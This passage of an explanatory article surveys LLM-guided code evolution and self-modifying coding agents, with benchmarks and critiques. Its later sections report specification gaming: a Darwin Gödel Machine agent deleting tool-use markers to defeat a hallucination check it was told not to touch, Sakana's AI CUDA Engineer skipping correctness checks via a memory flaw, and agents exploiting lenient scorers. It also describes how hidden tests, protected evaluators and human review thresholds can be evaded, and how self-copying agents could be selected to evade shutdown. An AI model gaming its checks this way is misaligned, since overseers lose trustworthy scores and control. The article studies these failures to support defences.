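| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many machines if necessary |
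| Language models | Small; larger ones didn't help | Leading models; better ones give better results |

The user supplies a starting program, with the parts that may change marked, and an evaluator that returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. **Sampling.** The program database picks a parent and several other past programs as inspiration.
2. **Prompt.** AlphaEvolve puts these programs into a prompt with their scores and output, any background the user has provided, and a request for an improvement.
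3. **Edit.** A language model replies with pieces of code to find in the parent and new code to put in their place. The first version used Gemini 2.0 Flash for speed and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ideas.
4. **Evaluation.** The evaluator runs the edited program on small tests, and continues to harder ones only if it does well.
5. **Selection.** The program goes into the database with its scores. The database combines islands with a grid like that of MAP-Elites.

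The language model can infer possible reasons for a program's low score from the prompt's description of what the program did, so each evaluation can provide more information than the score alone.

Novikov and colleagues' main example is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, though it needs more additions. His method also multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, if each matrix is treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of blocks and the method is used both on the blocks and within them. Methods with fewer multiplications existed, but they didn't work on blocks, so they couldn't speed up multiplying larger matrices.

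Finding such a method means writing a certain three-dimensional table of numbers as a sum of simple tables, each the product of three short lists. These simple tables are the three-dimensional version of the rank-one matrices in EGGROLL, and each one adds one multiplication to the method. For 4 × 4 matrices, the target table has 16 × 16 × 16 entries, and finding a method with 48 multiplications means finding 2,304 numbers.

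The seed program filled the lists with random numbers and used gradient descent, with the Adam algorithm, to bring the sum closer to the target. Gradient descent tends to produce numbers that are only nearly right, but the resulting method has to be exact, so the evaluator rounded the results to whole numbers and halves. It ran each program from several random starts and scored it by the fewest simple tables with which it succeeded and by the share of starts that reached that number. A program that reached 49 on three starts in ten therefore scored higher than one that reached 49 on only one in ten.

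The white paper prints an evolved program that is 15 mutations from the seed. The program still uses gradient descent to find the numbers, but evolution has improved the procedure around it. The evolved version uses AdamW instead of Adam and starts from smaller random numbers. It adds noise during training and sometimes replaces a number with a random one to help the search when it gets stuck. It also adds a penalty that pulls the numbers towards whole numbers and halves, and that grows stronger during training. Most of these are familiar tricks in machine learning, but finding a combination that suits one problem can take a person weeks.

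Programs evolved in this way found a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. When it is applied repeatedly to blocks of matrices with 4,096 rows, it needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. In June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas and colleagues published a version that doesn't need complex numbers.

### Results and what they beat

The table gives some of the results from May 2025. The engineering figures come from Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). A kernel is a small program that performs one basic operation on a chip.

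| Problem | Before | AlphaEvolve | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 4 × 4 complex matrices | 49 multiplications | 48 | Anyone |
| Multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 6 one | 93 multiplications | 90 | Anyone |
| Equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | Anyone |
| Side of the smallest known hexagon holding 11 unit hexagons | 3.943 | 3.930 | Anyone |
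| Scheduling jobs in Google's data centres | Earlier scheduling | Recovers 0.7% of computing capacity | Google only |
| Matrix multiplication kernel for Gemini | Earlier kernel | 23% faster | Google only |
| FlashAttention kernel | Compiler-optimized code | Up to 32.5% faster | Google only |

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

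The scheduling rule had been running in Google's data centres for over a year before the announcement, which makes its benefit more credible than if it had only been tested in a laboratory. Google DeepMind also says the faster Gemini kernel cut the model's training time by 1%, so that kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of total training time. This is a real but small example of an AI system speeding up the training of its successors.

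In a larger study, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano joined Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner of Google DeepMind to test AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and improved it in several. Such records can be broken quickly. In one of these problems, the second autocorrelation inequality, the aim is to find a function that makes a certain ratio as large as possible. AlphaEvolve reached 0.8962 in May 2025, two human researchers raised this to 0.9414, and AlphaEvolve then reached 0.9610.

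In March 2026, Ansh Nagda and two colleagues at Google used AlphaEvolve to raise the lower bounds for five Ramsey numbers by one each. The bound for R(3, 13), for example, rose from 60 to 61. R(3, 13) is the smallest number of guests at which a party must include either three people who all know one another or 13 who are all strangers. The proof of the new bound is a list of who knows whom among 60 guests, with neither group among them. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, credit the work with seven improved bounds instead of five.

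Google hasn't released AlphaEvolve's code, though it offers the system to cloud customers. Other groups have built open-source versions, including OpenEvolve and Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve. Bhan and colleagues used OpenEvolve to fill as many cells of a grid as possible without filling all nine crossings of any three rows and three columns. For an 11 × 21 grid it filled 116 cells, which matches the known upper limit and is therefore the maximum. They found the maximum for three grids, at a cost of $15 to $30 each, and gave the first lower bounds for 41 more. On seven grids whose maximum was already known, the search reached it for only four, so some of the new bounds can probably be improved.

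Another open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. With equal budgets, it also beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine.

Conventional software has also beaten some of AlphaEvolve's records. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) cites work by Berthold and others, who wrote the 11-hexagon problem as a set of equations and used general-purpose optimization programs to find a side of 3.9249, better than AlphaEvolve's 3.9301. ImprovEvolve reduced this to 3.9245. It has the language model write an easier kind of program, made up of three functions that create a starting arrangement, improve an arrangement and disturb it. A fixed loop then alternates between disturbing and improving. A result can therefore beat the previous human record without beating what good standard methods could do, and for many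 of these problems nobody had tried very hard.

### Evolving prompts and training the model during the search

Prompts, the instructions people write for a model, have no gradient either. *GEPA*, by Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues (2025), evolves them. It runs an AI system on a few tasks, shows a language model the transcripts, and asks it to work out what went wrong and rewrite the instructions. The model can sometimes find the fault from a single failure by reading the error message. To keep the population varied, GEPA selects parents from the prompts that do best on at least one training example, not just from those with the best average. In its first tests, on four tasks, GEPA outperformed GRPO by 10% on average with up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

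In all these systems the language model stays the same, so a search's discoveries are stored only in the programs and prompts. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), by Yiping Wang and colleagues, also trains the model by reinforcement learning during the search, so that it gets better at proposing changes for that particular problem. Using a model with only eight billion parameters, it packed 26 circles into a square with radii summing to 2.635983, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. TTT-Discover, by Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026), similarly trains a 120-billion-parameter model during the search. On the Erdős minimum overlap problem, where lower is better, it reached 0.380876, compared with AlphaEvolve's 0.380923.

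Ordinary reinforcement learning can also hinder discovery, because it raises the model's average score, while discovery depends on finding one very good program. If one model always writes programs that score 9, and another usually scores 5 but scores 12 once in a hundred tries, the first has the higher average, but only the second will find a program that scores 12.

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, used evolution strategies to train models of 20 to 30 billion parameters during a search. On circle packing, training improved the average program, but the best programs were better when the learning rate was set to zero, which left only random perturbations of the weights. Ordinary sampling with the weights unchanged worked better still. This result applies to evolution strategies and doesn't rule out the gradient-based training in TTT-Discover, which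 favours the highest scores and still has the best result of these systems on the Erdős problem.

### How much the evolution contributes

A modern language model can write a good optimization program without evolution. Measuring what evolution adds therefore requires comparing results with and without it, using the same model and the same budget.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, did this with ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. *Independent sampling* asks the model for many programs from scratch and keeps the best. *Sequential sampling* asks for a batch, shows the model a random few of the programs that ran, and asks for another batch. It never prefers a program for its score. Each method had $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential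 sampling did so on six. The table shows five of the nine:

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
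| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions (higher) | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |

ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem because running all three methods cost over $70 each time, so luck could have changed several of these results. AlphaEvolve probably had a far larger budget and more expert advice, and no $20 run came close to its result on the touching-spheres problem. Risi works at Sakana AI, which makes ShinkaEvolve, so the study isn't an attack from a rival.

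Human input made a larger difference than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing contains expert hints, such as putting larger circles in the centre. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve and the three other methods had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, all three of their methods reached 0.3482, a further gain nearly 20 times as large.

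Beck and colleagues agree that elaborate systems are unnecessary but think Gideoni and colleagues simplified too far. In their method, Hill Sampling, the model proposes 64 or 512 edits to the best program found so far. The best edit replaces that program if it scores at least as well, and the cycle repeats. The method uses no archive or crossover and doesn't try to keep variety. On circle packing, Hill Sampling clearly beat repeated sampling that always edited the original program. It reached 2.635983085 in under five hours on eight GPUs, or about $73 at $2 per GPU-hour, not counting the runs for tuning and comparison. On the Erdős problem it reached 0.380898 in 12 hours, ahead of AlphaEvolve but behind TTT-Discover.

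The circle-packing figure beats the previous record by less than a hundred-millionth, which Gideoni and colleagues would count as a tie. On the sums and differences of sets, Hill Sampling and ShinkaEvolve both scored 1.1095, while Gideoni and colleagues' independent sampling scored 1.1237 with a stronger model, although Beck and colleagues describe the earlier baselines as worse on all three problems they studied. Removing hints made no difference on circle packing, where they had mattered more before, but removing them hurt results badly on the Erdős problem.

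Hill Sampling is a form of evolutionary search, close to the one-parent algorithm that evolves a 20-bit string scored by its number of ones. Its success is evidence that selection works, and evidence against the need for the components other systems add to it. These three problems may have few dead ends, and archives and islands may still help on deceptive problems, but nobody has yet shown that they do so for code evolution on an equal budget.

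Giving each method the same amount of computation is difficult. Studies usually let each method generate the same number of programs, but an evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs and grows as the search goes on. Oved and colleagues at IBM analysed 600 logged runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks. The evolutionary systems used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per new program, while independent sampling used 4,000 to 6,000. Equal numbers of programs therefore gave evolution about six times the computation.

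When Oved and colleagues instead gave evolution and sampling the same number of tokens, evolution's lead was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and system, including one where sampling was slightly ahead. Its lead was 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. The researchers think that editing a good program keeps improving the results on this problem, whereas a fresh attempt is almost as good on the other tasks.

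These results favor evolution more than the paper's summary does, which says evolution's advantage is often an accounting artifact. Across the 15 combinations, counting tokens instead of programs lowered evolution's average lead only from 9% to 7%. The largest correction came from discarding programs that had exploited a flawed evaluator. A 5% lead can also be large, because records in circle packing can differ by much less. AlphaEvolve's record for 26 circles beat the previous one by less than 0.1%, so a method that is 4% behind is far from a record. The comparison also stopped at 28 to 48 million tokens, when sampling had nearly stopped improving but evolution hadn't, so Oved and colleagues call their margins lower bounds.

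The same group's *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) reports that the method that appears to win also depends on how a fixed budget is divided into runs. A budget of 8,000 programs, for example, allows 40 runs of 200 steps or eight runs of 1,000.

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reports the cheapest records. Its program keeps one solver, which Claude Fable 5.1 rewrites completely at each step. In 15 rounds on a home computer, for $27.72, the program improved the best known packings for ten numbers of circles between 101 and 114 by 2.4% to 5.4%. Packomania, the website that keeps these records, accepted all ten.

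In Sander's experiment, the starting solver had already beaten all ten circle-packing records before the model made its first change. The model's edits then raised the total by about 1%, so at least three-quarters of the improvement came from the starting solver. The old records were also weak. The record for 102 circles was lower than the one for 101, even though adding a tiny circle to the 101-circle packing would have beaten it. The program set no records for 26 or 32 circles, which researchers have studied much more. Sander's result shows that records are easy to break when nobody has worked to improve them, but it is little evidence on whether a search needs a population.

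Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 121 runs of four systems, each lasting 100 steps, in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* The most common edits adjusted a number in the program. Edits that changed the program's structure, made it faster or added an external library were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The best program was typically only four to six edits away from the seed, so most of the search went into branches that did not lead to it.

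Defenders of more elaborate systems can point to several results. When AlphaEvolve's developers switched the evolution off and gave the model the same starting program every time, results got worse on both problems they tried. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) has the model write several different programs in one reply, and more of them when an island gets stuck. It reports better and steadier results than its baselines for the same spending on model calls. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write and run its own experiments before it submits a program. With three models, this produced better programs for bin packing and factory scheduling than OpenEvolve did, with far fewer evaluations and at comparable cost.

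AgenticEvolve's gain came from better mutations, since an otherwise identical version without the experiments did worse. That fits Gideoni and colleagues' finding that the search algorithm matters less than what surrounds it. The white paper's test supports evolution itself, but Hill Sampling would also pass it, because it too builds on its best program.

### What an evaluator has to do

All of these methods, simple or elaborate, need an automatic evaluator that uses little compute and is hard to exploit. Romera-Paredes and colleagues add that the score should reward partial progress. They consider the search for mathematical proofs outside FunSearch's scope because a checker only accepts or rejects a proof.

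| Task | Automatic score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Packings, graphs, multiplication methods | Exact check of the finished object | The problem may reward only tiny gains |
| Chip kernels | Running time, plus a comparison with correct output | Tests can miss rare errors |
| Data-centre scheduling | Simulation of past workloads | Future workloads may differ |
| Programming contests | Score on public test cases | Programs can overfit to those cases |
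| Prompts and AI agents | Share of answers that are right | Small tests are noisy |
| Proofs | Accept or reject | No partial credit |
| Laboratory experiments | Usually none | Each trial is slow and needs people |

Evaluation speed matters because even an efficient search needs many trials. If each evaluation takes 1,000 seconds, testing a thousand candidates takes about 12 days on one machine, and many machines can share the work. If each takes a week in a laboratory, testing them one after another takes about 19 years. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments.

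Programs evolved for programming contests already show overfitting. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs that had improved on the public tests and scored them on the contests' private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems checked. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, though both had improved on the public ones.

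Noise in the scores causes similar problems. Gideoni and colleagues also used searches to design procedures for a language model to answer competition mathematics problems, scoring each design on three passes through the questions. The winning designs had mostly been lucky: when the researchers repeated the tests ten times, ShinkaEvolve's design and the one from independent sampling were indistinguishable, and both did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

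Writing the evaluator can take longer than running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which scores would lead the system to valid solutions. Google DeepMind says it set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, but those problems came with exact definitions of success.

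## Self-modifying agents and the exploitation of flawed fitness measures

Code evolution can also modify the agent that writes the code. A coding agent consists of a language model and ordinary software that gives the model its instructions, runs the commands it generates and determines when to stop. If an agent improves this software, the next version may be better at coding, and therefore at making further improvements. Since 2025, several systems built on this idea have raised their scores on coding and other tasks. Like all evolutionary search, they depend on their evaluators, and some of the higher scores came from flaws in the tests.

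### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, was a theoretical program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change would help. Nobody can prove this about most changes to real AI software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system begins with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and can view or overwrite whole files. It then repeats five steps 80 times:

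1. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of a task on which the parent failed and describes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts 50 more, and on the harder benchmark the best agents go on to a total of 200.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

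The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few working offspring. If an agent solves a share *α* of its tasks and has *n* working offspring, its chance of selection is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}.$$

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four offspring gets a selection weight of 0.10, while one that solves 20% and has no offspring gets 0.047, so the search still returns to weak agents fairly often. Once the stronger agent has nine offspring, the two are about equally likely to be picked.

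Zhang and colleagues tested the system on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problems from open-source Python projects, and on Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages. The share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some of that difference is probably luck, because the search picks the highest of many noisy scores, and chance alone moves a score on 50 tasks by about seven points either way.

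The changes were ordinary software engineering. The evolved agents could replace a chosen piece of text without rewriting the whole file. They tried again if the first attempt changed nothing or edited only the tests, and they made several attempts and used a model to choose among them. The best human-designed open-source agent that the SWE-bench team had checked by April 2025 solved 51% of the same 200 tasks. The search therefore roughly matched good human design, starting from a deliberately simple agent.

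The researchers also ran versions with parts of the method removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive; always modify the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-modification; the starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Archive, but always modify the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |

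Roughly 60% of the gain remained when the starting agent made every change, so most of the gain didn't require agents to become better at modifying themselves, though the rest may have. With the full method, 51% of the new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made the changes. The version without an archive is a weak comparison because it continues from the newest agent even when that agent is worse than its parent. Always modifying the best agent is a fairer test of whether variety helps, and the full method beat that approach by 8 to 10 points.

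However, one full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while the runs without an archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000 each. Testing a single agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350, so testing costs more when a method produces more working agents. Three full runs on Polyglot gave similar results, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

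Much of the system stays fixed. The agents can't change how the archive works, how the program picks parents or how it scores them. They also use language models whose weights never change. The researchers tested how far the improvements depend on the model by running the starting and evolved agents with different ones:

| Benchmark | Model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
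| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalize across models. That fairly describes the SWE-bench results, but on Polyglot the gains almost disappeared with a new model. The starting agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did slightly better on Polyglot than the evolved agent with o3-mini, so changing the model helped as much as 80 rounds of evolution.

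Transfer between benchmarks was uneven too. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. That agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, where the starting agent scored 20.0%.

### Hyperagents and the procedure that makes the changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on coding being useful for self-modification, so the approach doesn't automatically carry over to other tasks. An agent that gets better at reviewing papers, for example, may not get better at rewriting its own code. People also wrote the step that decides what to improve, and they wrote it for coding. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined the part that performs the task and the part that makes changes into one program that can edit both. At first, the only instruction to the part that makes changes was to modify any of the code.

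On the coding benchmark Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. The more informative tests were outside coding. In one, the agent read a research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. Median test accuracy over five runs rose from 0% to 71%, while an existing reviewing agent scored 63%. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so its judgment improved by much less than 71 points. One evolved agent that accepted 94% of papers was right 52% of the time, which suggests that a fairer baseline is about 50%.

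In another test, agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. During evolution the robot had to walk forward, and in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. Rewarding height alone makes the robot stand tall, which scores 0.348. The evolved agents usually wrote rewards that made it jump, with a median score of 0.372. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to both tasks by hand scored 59% on papers and 0.348 on the robot. Hyperagents did better on both, but the differences were not statistically significant. Their clearest advantage is that they needed no manual adaptation.

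Zhang and colleagues then took the evolved procedure for making changes and applied it to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The starting grader again scored zero because of its format.

| Parts transferred from the earlier tasks | Median gain after 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 0 points |
| Only the part that performs the task | 10 points |
| Only the part that makes changes | 62 points |
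| Both | 63 points |

The useful part was therefore the evolved procedure, which included a record of which versions had scored well and a memory of what earlier changes had done. But this mainly tests how quickly the procedure gets a broken grader working. With 200 attempts and further self-modification, runs from the original starting agent reached 61% and runs with transfer reached 64%, a difference that was also not significant. Improving a grader that already worked was harder. Its accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

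Hyperagents still use frozen language models, and in the main experiments researchers kept the evaluators and the rule for choosing parents fixed. Other research focuses on that rule. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants. This could help it find agents that have mediocre scores themselves but are good starting points for later ones.

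### Organon and Infinity Machine

Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, add self-modification to the kind of program search that AlphaEvolve performs. One agent runs the search and can pause it to rewrite the rules for choosing parents, making mutations, keeping candidates and storing notes. The population and its history survive each revision. They compared this system with OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX, using the same language model and up to 100 candidates per task.

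| Tasks | Organon's results |
|---|---|
| Ten programming-contest problems | Best on all ten; average score 20.5% above the next system |
| Four GPU programs | Fastest on three |
| Three mathematical constructions | Best on one |
| Four computer-systems problems | Best on three, by as little as 0.0045%; tied on one |

Some revisions corrected the agent's own mistakes. On one contest problem, it had written a survival rule backwards, so the program kept the five worst candidates. The agent fixed the error and then restored a discarded candidate, which became an ancestor of the final winner.

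It is hard to tell how much of Organon's lead comes from changing its own search, because Ahmed and colleagues leave to future work a test of the same agent with its search rules frozen. They report that on 14 of the 21 tasks, at least 70% of the improvement came after the first revision. But that revision typically came after only four candidates, so most of the improvement would probably have come after that point anyway. The systems also had equal numbers of candidates but not necessarily equal numbers of tokens, and Organon uses extra tokens to analyse its own search. It doesn't yet carry its revisions from one task to the next.

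The discoveries in *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, are more striking but are weaker evidence for self-modification. The paper describes agents that each work on a problem for up to an hour, writing and running their own search programs. The system worked on fourteen problems, at a cost of about $180 in model usage, and improved four published results in quantum information. One improvement was tiny, raising a certified noise threshold from 0.064956 to 0.064966. Another reduced the number of terms needed to represent a certain quantum state from twelve to ten. On a benchmark for arranging quantum circuits, the system added 9,312 gates, compared with 13,044 for the best published method.

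The system can propose changes to its own prompts, tools and memory, and a part of the software that it cannot edit tests them before they are adopted. It tried once to adopt a set of lessons it had written for itself, but the change failed the test because it raised costs too much. Ganesan says that changes he made by hand were decisive for several results. In three runs without human help after launch, the system chose its own problem, wrote the evaluator, and matched but did not beat the existing record.

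### How evolution exploits a test

Evolutionary algorithms exploited badly chosen scores long before they used language models. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and colleagues collected researchers' accounts of this in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one case, researchers used GenProg, a system that repairs programs by evolution, to fix a faulty sorting program. Their test checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that passed by returning an empty list, since an empty list has no items out of order.

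In another case, the biologist Charles Ofria was studying small computer programs that copied themselves, and wanted to block mutations that made them copy faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied faster than its parent. Copying sped up anyway, because the programs had evolved to respond to inputs that occurred only in the test by not copying themselves. When Ofria made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, programs evolved that used the faster method only some of the time, so some of them passed by chance.

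In a separate experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine exploited a test for a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its result as text without running the command. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's software add markers to the log whenever it used a tool. If the markers then appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers from the log. The fault remained, but the check could no longer detect it because the model had no markers to imitate.

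The researchers had told the agents not to change the markers and had hidden the code that checked for them. Zhang and colleagues report that such exploits were more common when the checking code was visible. Hiding the code did not prevent the exploit here, because it relied on evidence from software that the agent could edit. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating, partly by removing text describing tool calls that had never happened.

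Recent code-evolution systems have also exploited flaws in their evaluators. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolved faster programs for Nvidia chips, and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers soon found that some of the results were wrong. Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had used a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid some correctness checks. The mathematicians who tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems also encountered loopholes, for instance where a verifier checked a condition only at sample points. A function required to be positive everywhere can pass such a test even if it is negative between the points.

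In Infinity Machine, agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single iteration.

### Why more search finds more flaws

Suppose one proposed program in 10,000 exploits a flaw and gets a perfect score. The chance that a search of *N* independent proposals includes at least one is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^N.$$

If each proposal independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, the chance that at least one does is 1% for 100 proposals, 63% for 10,000 and over 99.99% for 100,000. A better language model can raise this chance as much as a larger search can. If the model can infer how the evaluator works and one in 100 of its proposals exploits the flaw, the chance is 63% after 100 proposals.

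Legitimate improvement usually gets harder as scores rise. If legitimate scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 candidates is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above. Searching a hundred times as many candidates therefore adds less than 1.5 standard deviations, while a single exploit may reach the maximum score. Selection then copies the exploit because it outscores every legitimate candidate, and later mutations can build on it.

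More search does not cause this harm when the evaluator is exactly right. For example, a correct check for whether a list of points contains three on a line stays correct however many programs propose lists. Most of the agents discussed here have less clear-cut goals, such as good judgment about papers or reliable use of tools, and their scores measure only part of those goals.

### Hidden tests, protected evaluators and human review

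Hidden tests are the most common protection. Organon chose contest programs using public cases and kept its lead on private ones. The smaller gain on the full Polyglot benchmark shows how such a test can correct an inflated score, and private contest tests have exposed overfitting in other code-evolution systems. But hidden cases help only if they lack the flaw in the public ones. A program that always returns an empty list would pass any number of hidden sorting tests if they checked only the order. Hidden scores also lose their value if researchers use them repeatedly to choose between candidates, because the selection then starts to fit the hidden tests.

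A second protection is to keep the evaluator and its evidence out of the agent's reach. In Infinity Machine, software that the agent can't edit records tool calls, so the agent can't hide them by changing its own log. This software also runs solutions in a fresh, isolated environment. For four of Infinity Machine's quantum results, exact arithmetic or arithmetic with guaranteed error bounds confirmed the final answer, which closes the kind of loophole left by checking only sample points.

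Infinity Machine's three unassisted runs tested how much of the checking could be automated. The software first ran each agent-written evaluator on cases with known answers. A second agent then tried to construct invalid solutions that would pass. After the search, a third agent, which had never seen the evaluator, wrote its own checker. These precautions revealed that one task's supposed record was out of date. But Ganesan reports that in one run worse solutions scored higher, and none of the checks detected the error. Agreement between two programs on a score does not establish whether a higher score is better.

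People have caught some of what automatic checks missed. The Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers identified the missing markers as an exploit, and outsiders exposed the false speed-ups at Sakana AI. In the main SWE-bench experiments, the model that suggested improvements could see the private tests, so the researchers read the logs and code changes, and found no answers written into the agents. Reading everything is feasible for 80 agents but not for thousands. Infinity Machine therefore sends a self-modification to a person only if it raises the score by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It is sensible to look for exploits where the score jumps suddenly, but a series of smaller increases could stay below the limit.

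### Breeders and ecosystems

In all these experiments, people decide what counts as success and the software copies agents accordingly. In a 2026 *PNAS* paper on evolvable AI, Eörs Szathmáry and colleagues call this the breeder scenario, by analogy with farmers choosing which animals to breed. They contrast it with an ecosystem scenario, in which nobody chooses which systems get copied and selection favours whatever spreads.

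Breeders' control over the results of selection depends on how well they measure what they want. Choosing the hens that individually lay the most eggs can also favour aggressive hens, which injure others in shared cages. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir instead selected whole cages by their combined performance, and deaths fell sharply within a few generations. Breeders can fix such a mistake because they still decide which animals reproduce.

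In an ecosystem there may be no one in a position to do that, and attempts at control become part of the selection. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Ofria's programs are a closer parallel to self-copying AI agents, because their fitness was how well they copied themselves. Ofria tried to remove fast copying, but his test favoured programs that copied slowly only while he was testing them. If AI agents could copy themselves with variations and without permission, shutting down the ones people detected would similarly favour those that were harder to detect.

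One objection is that AI agents lack the independence of bacteria. The self-modifying agents described here reproduce only when the surrounding program copies them. A large language model also needs electricity and expensive chips, and the owner of the chips can turn them off. But an agent's own software is small, and it can connect over the internet to a model that someone else runs. So the need for chips and electricity limits agents less than it limits models, as long as someone keeps paying for the model.

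The boundary between breeding AI systems and letting them evolve in an ecosystem is also unclear. People already copy and modify one another's prompts, agents and fine-tuned models. Each person chooses deliberately, but nobody decides what the whole process should favour, so popularity can spread traits that nobody would have selected on purpose. Companies can counteract this, at least in their own products, by testing them before release.

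Programs that can copy themselves freely don't necessarily become more capable. Those in the Tierra simulation eventually stopped producing much that was new. An ecosystem of AI agents could likewise become hard to remove without becoming much more intelligent. One important difference is that a language model can propose useful changes, while Tierra's changes were random.
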